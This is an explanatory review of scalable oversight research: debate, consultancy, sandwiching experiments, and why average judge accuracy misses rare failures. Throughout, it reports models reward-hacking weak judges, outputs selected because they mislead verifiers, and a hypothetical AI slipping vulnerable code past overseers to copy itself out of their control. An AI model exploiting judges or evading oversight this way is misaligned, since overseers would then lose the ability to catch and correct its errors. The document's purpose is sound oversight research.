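The main experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions in much the same fields as before. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. As before, 75% of the answers were correct. Participants knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

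Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for what to look up to check its answer. They scored 73%, and those without suggestions scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first and larger wave of participants, people with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and began paying $15 for each correct answer.

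Poor advice may explain the lack of benefit. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a lay person towards the truth. The experiment is therefore a fair test of these suggestions, but a weaker test of whether good ones would help.

More worryingly, after 20 minutes of research meant to check GPT-4's answer, participants in both groups became more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant could not understand enough of a legal question to reach a view, and sided with the AI because it was usually right.

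Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to trust an answer a little more. But if people weighed their findings correctly, research should on average make them less confident in false answers, and research that turned up nothing useful should leave their confidence unchanged. The average increase suggests that participants gave too much weight to whatever agreed with GPT-4. Another possible explanation is that the 12 questions were unusual. GPT-4 may have got them wrong because the most accessible material on them is misleading, and the same material would have misled participants. The research still had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

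Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also scored 73% overall. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers. The two best, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. This fits the idea that seeing an answer pulls everybody towards it, which protects weak researchers and holds strong ones back. But the group was tiny, and the experimenters had not assigned people to it at random.

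### Other experiments on people working with AI

Researchers outside AI safety have often compared people, AI systems and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

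Combining people and AI produced better results than either alone when people had outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people (g = −0.54). This is evidence against the view that scalable oversight will work without a carefully designed protocol.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same interface for two tasks, with AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI alone. The hotel figures are almost the same as those for the participants who questioned GPT-3.5 without first reading its arguments.

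On MMLU, Bowman's participants and the assistant each scored 57.2% working alone, so conditions favored a combination of the two. On timed QuALITY, the assistant alone led by more than 10 points, yet participants working with it still outscored it, contrary to the general pattern. This is another reason to consider QuALITY the stronger result.

The pooled experiments are only indirect evidence about oversight, because most of them tested simple advice. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person received input from an algorithm and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work into separate parts for people and AI in advance. Most of the systems also predate today's chatbots, but the overall results for newer ones are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again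 did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison. Results varied widely, and combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

The typical experiment may also give people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained itself, the combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone if participants got this feedback (g = 0.30), but did clearly worse than the better of the two if they got none (g = −0.31). The first estimate is quite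 uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result.

If Berger and colleagues are right, people can learn when to trust an AI, and the pessimistic averages understate how well they would do with practice. In that case, the 2022 experiment was also an unusually favourable test, because its participants saw the correct answer after every question and could ask the assistant to explain itself. Bowman and colleagues looked for signs of learning and found that accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. That makes a large learning effect less likely, although participants may have learned what they could from the first few questions. People overseeing a superhuman system could practise on problems with known answers, but they would have to assume that the model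 is just as trustworthy on problems without them.

### How far the criticism reaches

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply to the simple protocols and settings they tested and are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-turn debates, and all their questions had two possible answers. They expect that confirmation bias might be weaker with better protocols or expert judges. They say only that deference "likely contributed" to the 2022 result, and they do not offer this explanation for QuALITY.

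The 2022 experiment also achieved what Bowman and colleagues intended, which was to show that suitable tasks existed and that a model could help people with them. Deference is useful too as long as people know things that a model doesn't, because combining their knowledge with the model's produces better answers, which developers can use for training. But it becomes less useful as models learn more, whereas a method of scalable oversight should become more useful.

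The MMLU result is therefore very little evidence about superhuman oversight, since people who never caught a mistake could have produced it. The QuALITY result is more informative, but it comes from a setting where people can check a model's claims against a text they trust. To tell oversight from deference, researchers need to report how often judges accept the model's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones.

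Sandwiching experiments also need a baseline that fairly reflects how well judges do by simply trusting the model. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy, and they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten it with a frontier model as the consultant. Debate had improved human judges' performance only relative to assigned consultancy.

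## Why debate succeeds on some tasks and not on others

The best-known successes of debate come from questions about a story that the debaters have read and the judge hasn't. Critics say this setting makes debate look more effective than it is, because the debaters can supply the missing text a few verified quotations at a time. People overseeing superhuman AI would be missing an ability rather than a text, and quotations can't supply that.

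### Debates about a hidden story

Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from debates of one or two turns on such questions. Michael and colleagues let debates run longer. After each round, the judge could question the debaters and then either decide or accept a small penalty to continue. Judges picked the correct one of two answers in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 assigned consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

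The researchers then read the transcripts in which judges had chosen the wrong answer. In 52% of these consultancies, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge never got the key evidence out of them. In a debate, the opposing debater has a strong incentive to quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. More skilful debaters might therefore improve judges' accuracy, unless debaters arguing for the wrong answer also became more skilful and cancelled out the gain.

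When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the benefit of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancy, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell when the consultant is defending a wrong answer.

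*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) improved AI debates by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges then scored 88% with debate, 78% with assigned consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the scores were 76%, 54% and 48%. People who can read the stories score at least 89% on questions of this kind, so the true ceiling is between 89% and 100%. For human judges, debate therefore recovered between 0.70 and 0.97 of the gap between the 60% baseline and that ceiling.

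Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. They made 20 AI debaters of varying skill and rated them in a tournament by how often they persuaded the judge. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a higher rating. With consultants, the judge made more mistakes when the consultant was more persuasive. A trend of this kind is more useful than a single score because nobody can measure how truthful a superhuman system is on questions without known answers, but developers can always measure how often it wins. They could safely train it to win if winning and truthfulness rose together.

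There are two reasons to discount this trend a little. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters, those at GPT-4's level. They also note that the AI judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees with the consultant scores 50% in assigned consultancy, so some of the contrast between the two protocols came from this judge's tendency to agree.

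Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a judge that didn't have this weakness. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, without using correct answers, by having copies of it debate each other and reinforcing the speeches that the judge found convincing. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Consultants also learned to be more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate with them. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before, whereas the consultant seemed to quote fewer.

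### Evidence or argument

The same team compared four ways of presenting arguments to the judge, which makes it possible to see where the benefit of debate comes from:

- In an ordinary assigned consultancy, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the researchers averaged the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's, accuracy was 75%.
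- In debate, where each side could reply to the other, it was 77%.

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate therefore came without any rebuttal. Single-turn debates, where rebuttal is impossible, also went as well as two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation affected the judge's decisions. The judge benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. This is a difficulty for the original proposal, which relies on each debater exposing flaws that the judge would have missed.

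Khan and colleagues tested the role of quotations more directly, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When debaters could argue but not quote, the judge became less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up. The judge was much more accurate when debaters could quote but not argue than when they could do both, so on this task verified quotations helped the judge and arguments made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. They accept that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence.

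These two experiments are the critics' best evidence. They suggest that debate about a hidden story is largely a way of finding the right passages, and that a judge who has them can settle the question alone.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge in three of nine tasks. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat assigned consultancy across all three types of task. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with the simpler alternative of having the judge answer without help.

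On the hidden-article tasks, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than without help. But every judge was even more accurate when it could read the article itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone, though Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and so wasn't a weaker overseer. Persuasive debaters also raised accuracy less, and less consistently, than Khan and colleagues had found.

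Kenton and colleagues suggest an explanation that would be less damaging to debate. Companies train language models to answer questions and hardly ever to judge debates, so the task was unfamiliar to these judges. If that is right, debate might help human judges where it doesn't help models. Two later experiments have tested people on questions about the real world.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who followed a debate, and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, among those who worked with an assigned consultant. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people who began with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised accuracy among similar people from 64.2% to 71.1%.

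*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent human experiment. Across several protocols, 507 participants chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no private text to quote from. The experimenters relied instead on the model being more capable overall, including at persuasion. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with assigned consultancy.

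This is the best evidence so far that debate can help people when nobody hides a text from them, but it is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. By design, about half of the participants started out with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group was right only 41% of the time before reading anything, which is worse than chance. Guessing at random would have raised its accuracy to 50%, so about half of the gain required no ability to tell truth from falsehood. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. After reading three rounds of argument from a frontier model on each side, people in the debate group were still wrong 42% of the time.

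When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups of people and gave more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were again mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds.

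| Experiment | Questions about | Judges | Accuracy without help (%) | Assigned consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | hidden story | people | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | hidden story | people | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | hidden story | people | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
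| Arnesen and colleagues | hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo, further trained | not reported | 68 | 77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | people | 61 (consultancy group), 63 (debate group) | 60 | 70 |
| Carro and colleagues | little-known science | people | 51 (consultancy group), 41 (debate group) | 49 | 58 |

### What a critic needs

Two other experiments from 2026 help explain why debate works on some tasks where the judge can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

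Elasky and colleagues scored judges by giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Scores improved only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

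The judge doesn't have to be nearly as able as the debaters. In one of the successful pairs, the proposer and critic were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%. But a critic can point to the place where a proposed solution breaks the pattern, or name an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and a judge who could never have found the flaw can check that it is there. Such a counterexample does the same job as a verified quotation from a story. This suggests that it matters less whether the experimenter has hidden a text than whether the dispute comes down to something small that the judge can check. (Rebuttals made no measurable difference here either, and a single critique brought nearly all the benefit.)

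The other experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used debate for its original purpose, training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they trained the same model to act as a critic as well, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

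Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. In terms of the gap recovered, that is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

Two points is a small gain. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak afterwards, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

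The success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this, but it also cut potentially helpful explanations short. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless designers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

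So debate can work without a hidden text, but the critics are right that its largest gains come when the judge can't see the story, and that it has helped human judges much less on questions about science they don't know.

### How the baseline changes the result

The size of debate's advantage also depends on what researchers compare debate with. In most experiments with assigned answers, debate clearly beats consultancy, but the consultant in these experiments is assigned an answer regardless of whether it is correct, so the judge gains nothing by simply trusting the consultant.

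The human consultancies of Michael and colleagues show how much this matters. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. Given their overall accuracy of 74%, they must have been right in about 88% of the cases where the consultant was honest:

assigned consultancy: 0.5 × 88 + 0.5 × 60 = 74

Now suppose that the same judges, no more skilful than before, face a consultant who chooses which answer to defend and chooses correctly 90% of the time:

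open consultancy: 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60 = 85

Debate would still score 84% here, because a debate always includes someone arguing for the right answer. But it would trail consultancy by one point instead of leading by ten, even though the judges' skill hasn't changed. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 90%, higher than either method.

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment would probably also have done better without debate, by always believing GPT-4-Turbo as a consultant free to choose its side. It answered about 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story, while the judges achieved 88% with debate. The difference is much larger in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Gemini 3 Flash picked the true statement 93% of the time before reading any debate, so participants would have done far better by copying its answer than by judging an argument between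 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

Kenton and colleagues measured this effect in 2024, comparing open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it thinks correct and the other has to oppose it. Debate's consistent lead over assigned consultancy did not carry over to this comparison. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges again did better with open consultancy.

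Open consultancy isn't necessarily the better way to oversee a model, because its judges believed the model about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges followed the model less often overall, and they did much better when it was wrong but somewhat worse when it was right. The invented example above has the same pattern. The judge would accept four of every ten wrong answers under consultancy and fewer than two under debate, if debate works as well on the questions that the model gets wrong. This difference has little effect on total accuracy because wrong answers are rare. Kenton and colleagues think noticing the stronger model's mistakes is perhaps the most important thing a judge can do in training, since rewarding those mistakes would reinforce them.

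Researchers have good reasons for using assigned consultancy. It produces as many wrong answers as right ones, so a modest number of sessions is enough to measure both kinds of error. It also imitates the worst case of RLHF, as Michael and colleagues intended. And it tests whether a method favours the truth at all, because a method that persuades people equally well of true and false answers only passes on whatever the model says. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if their listeners weren't confident to begin with. Truth gave these models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. Each participant heard only one side, so the experiment is weak evidence about debate, but it suggests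 that a method could fail to favour the truth.

Recchia and colleagues object that assigned consultancy leaves out another danger, that people may trust a model too much when they know it is usually right. Judges in assigned consultancy know that the model is wrong half the time, so they have no reason to trust it that much. Recchia and colleagues therefore prefer open consultancy as a baseline, and they knew of no protocol that had beaten it with human judges and a frontier model.

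The closest results each lack one part of such a test. The studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues used human judges, but compared debate with consultants who argued for assigned answers. Elasky and colleagues beat open consultancy with recent models, but their judges were language models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also beat a baseline in which the model defends its own answer, again with an AI judge. These results make it more plausible that a protocol could pass the test with human judges, but they don't replace the test, because Carro and colleagues found that people and AI judges can respond very differently to the same debates.

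### What hidden-text tasks are good for

Defenders of hidden-text tasks can say that these tasks isolate one real part of the problem, which is that an overseer often could understand the relevant evidence but has no time to find it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues give the examples of summaries of long documents and of long records of a coding agent's actions. A person can't read a whole record like that, but can look at the three lines that a critic points to. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story, which suggests that debate is good at finding the lines that matter.

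Judges have no prior knowledge of a hidden story, so any accuracy they gain must come from the debaters. This also makes hidden stories a cleaner test than exam questions, which judges may partly know how to answer.

Khan and colleagues add that checkable evidence may exist outside stories too. They expect useful forms of debate to depend on it, with debaters quoting trusted sources, running simulations to settle mathematical disputes or citing experimental data in physics. The counterexamples in the programming tasks are an early case of this. If most disputes with a superhuman system depended on such evidence, success with hidden stories would be quite good evidence that humans could oversee it.

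Khan and colleagues themselves give two reasons for doubt. A scientific question may depend on a large literature instead of one short story, and a model may know things from its training that it can't cite and no tool can easily verify. Quotations also help the judge more on some tasks than on others. Any adult who reads the decisive sentence of a short story understands it, which more or less settles the question. Someone who can't program may confirm that a suspicious line is in the code and still have no idea whether it is dangerous. Everyone would be in that position with code that no expert fully understands.

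## What average accuracy says about rare failures

The results so far are averages. For example, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates about hidden stories. An average is a good guide when each mistake does little harm, but a poor one to worst-case failures, the rare or deliberately produced outputs that a judge approves although they are seriously wrong or harmful. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of an AI that gets one piece of vulnerable code past its overseers and uses it to copy itself out of their control. The benchmark measures how much better an AI scores with the judge for arguing the truth than for arguing a falsehood. It averages this over 100 questions, so the result can be good even if the AI scores better by lying on a few of them. The paper names worst-case scores as an important next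 step.

Critics of average accuracy argue that the tests are too small to measure how often rare failures happen. They also argue that failures can become much more common than they were in the test when developers use a judge's ratings to choose among outputs.

### How much a small test can rule out

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes in n independent decisions. If the judge's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives what statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

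(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A perfect score on 100 questions is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million decisions. The true rate could be far lower, but a test this small can't show that. To show that a judge fails less than once in a million decisions, researchers would need about three million decisions in a row without a failure. Bowman and colleagues used 100 questions per task, and their participants got far more than 3% of them wrong.

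The bound is even looser for the mistake that matters most, approving a wrong answer, because only the questions the model gets wrong test for it. If the model gets 10 of the 100 questions wrong, a judge with a perfect score has rejected just ten wrong answers. A judge who approves one wrong answer in four on average would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper about automated judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, cites research in which language models correctly rejected fewer than 25% of bad outputs.

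Elasky and colleagues counted the two kinds of error separately. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. But this is an average over ordinary wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how the judge would treat the most deceptive solution in ten thousand.

All of this assumes that the cases in deployment resemble the test cases. If a judge did well on exam questions and short stories, but the deployed model writes software that no expert fully understands, even the 3% bound no longer applies.

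Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each case came to a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that try to get dangerous chemical and biological information out of Anthropic's models. For each prompt, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even when such an answer was very unlikely to appear in a single attempt. They then fitted a trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small set and extended it to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

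The same approach might work for judges. Researchers could have a judge rule on each wrong answer many times, estimate how likely the judge is to approve it, and extrapolate from the answers it is most likely to approve. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, and always to more prompts of the same kind. Going from 100 questions to a million decisions is a factor of ten thousand, and the trend might not hold for a new kind of question.

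### When the highest rating wins

Developers often generate several outputs and keep the one that the judge rates highest, a procedure called best-of-N selection. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand misleads the judge, and that the judge rates it above every honest candidate. It then wins whenever it turns up among the N candidates:

P(misleading output chosen) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

| Candidates to choose from | Chance of choosing a misleading one |
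|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A test on 100 random outputs would contain no misleading ones about 90% of the time, so this judge would usually get a perfect score. But a developer who used the same judge to pick the best of 1,000 candidates would get a misleading output more than half the time.

The example is deliberately severe. If misleading outputs got the same spread of ratings from the judge as honest ones, they would still make up one in a thousand after selection. The danger depends on what sort of output gets the highest ratings, and average accuracy is almost no help in finding that out.

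*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes checking a judge before training by measuring its selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two texts. One automated judge of explanations had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because it checked only the final decision, and faithful and unfaithful explanations both contained the right one. Selection error is closer to what developers need to know, but it is an average over pairs. In the invented example, a judge who ranked all the honest candidates correctly would have a selection error of only about 0.2%.

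Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) report in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* that picking the best-rated of eight presentations raised the share of defective software patches that an AI judge approved from 12% to 44%.

Training also selects for whatever the judge rates highly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, to keep its accuracy low, and trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers did not rise in this way.

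Zhou found the same pattern in programming and competition mathematics using best-of-N selection without any training. This suggests that the model could already produce the misleading answers, and that they were selected because the judge preferred them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about wrong programs that pass faulty tests.

Zhou's figures come from a model that was usually wrong. The gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct cannot exceed the share that are wrong, so the gap must be small when a model is very accurate. It was only about 9 points for a model of the same size that could reason before answering and was right 84% of the time. That small gap is reassuring about average quality, but not about the risk of a single harmful output.

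The claim that training always pushes towards misleading outputs is also too strong. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different acceptable wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because a wrong answer rewarded on one problem was not rewarded on the other 63, and the model used the same parameters for all of them. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share ended at 16%, not clearly different from the start, but at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points.

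Other research also suggests that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that random errors by the judge degrade training gradually, whereas a consistent loophole can ruin it. One loophole triggered by the word "python" cut a model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%, but a loophole that worked only half the time went unexploited. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, but rose throughout when a tenth were wrong.

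A judge's one-off mistake may do no harm in training and may even disappear. The critics' argument is strongest for weaknesses that a model can exploit in many cases. A test can still miss such a weakness if the untrained model hardly ever produces an output that exploits it.

### Where mistakes can be absorbed

Defenders can reply that in many uses no single mistake matters much, and that average quality is the right measure for those uses. Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about how the system behaves over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This definition excludes any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

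In such a setting, developers do not have to foresee every tricky case. They let the system make decisions, judge a fresh sample of them and train on those judgements. When the world changes or the system encounters something new, it performs badly for a while and then adapts. The total harm during that period is small because each bad decision does little harm.

Christiano states the aim formally. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train on the first of them, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss should grow no faster than

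ρ × k × √T

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and k is 100. Ignoring a constant factor, the total loss over a million decisions is then $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps learning. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this form only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

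If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ equals the total value at stake, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The system also can't learn from a mistake if nobody can retrain it afterwards.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to arrange a low-stakes setting for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. Throughout, the developers use debate to judge the AI's actions and keep retraining it on the results. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as the most damaging action available, and argue that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the AI could fit into one session.

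An AI that errs in 1% of its actions will take about ten bad actions in 1,000. If the errors are independent, sabotage that requires 50 bad actions will almost certainly fail, but the AI will almost certainly have an opportunity for sabotage that requires just one. The same error rate can therefore be safe in one setting and disastrous in another, and a sandwiching experiment measures at best the error rate.

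Buhl and colleagues say that their argument doesn't hold where stakes are high. Two of its four main claims fail there, because a few errors are enough to cause disaster and developers can't wait for retraining to correct them. They hope that people make fewer mistakes about more severe matters, so that the remaining errors would be minor. That seems plausible for crude harms, but they offer no evidence for it. They also hope to generate many candidate actions and apply something like the training process to them before the AI acts. But if the AI then takes the action that the judge rates highest, the selection problem returns.

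Low stakes do not remove all danger, even when every decision is reversible. Retraining corrects only the mistakes the judge eventually recognises. If the judge keeps approving the same kind of mistake, each round of training reinforces it. Christiano acknowledges that a society with strong safeguards against sudden change could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

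### Testing the dangerous cases more often

The other reply is that researchers don't have to wait for rare failures to turn up by chance. Roger points out in *Protocol evaluations* that a naive test for a catastrophe caused by a single action would have to run longer than the deployment itself. Roger proposes testing more of the situations where such failures are likely, such as tasks that give an AI enough access to cause a catastrophe.

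This can save an enormous amount of testing. Suppose that serious failures happen only when an AI handles security credentials, and that this makes up one in 10,000 of its decisions. If researchers test 3,000 of these cases and find no failures, the failure rate among them is probably below 0.1%, which makes the overall rate less than one in ten million:

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

To establish the same bound with randomly chosen decisions, they would need about 30 million. Assigned consultancy already applies this idea to ordinary mistakes.

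The calculation depends on serious failures happening only in tasks that involve security credentials. If they also happen when the AI writes documentation, the 3,000 tests provide no information about those failures. Researchers can oversample only the dangers they have thought of, and a system that exceeds every expert may well fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

The test cases must also resemble the real ones, which Roger considers the main difficulty. Researchers testing whether an AI would misuse access to a power grid cannot give it the real grid. The more they change to keep the test safe, the less they learn about how the AI would behave in deployment. Even a realistic test cannot rule out every failure. Three thousand clean results are still consistent with one failure per thousand dangerous cases, which is far too many if each failure is irreversible.

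### Mistakes that all judges share

Adding more judges can help catch rare errors, but how much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If a false research paper has a 10% chance of getting past each of ten independent judges, it has one chance in ten billion of getting past all of them. But if the judges share a blind spot, it may get past all ten as easily as it got past the first.

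*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often judges share their worst mistakes. In 84 cases where one automated judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three large language models gave the same wrong answer 73 times. For another judge's 12 most confident errors about health-related answers, the three models agreed with the error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 if their mistakes had been independent. People who consult the same assistant can also share confident mistakes, as the 2022 experiment showed.

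Zhou tried to stop the mathematics model from exploiting its judge by using a panel of judges from three model families and accepting an answer only if all three approved. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. Making a judge commit to its own answer before considering the model's worked much better, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%.

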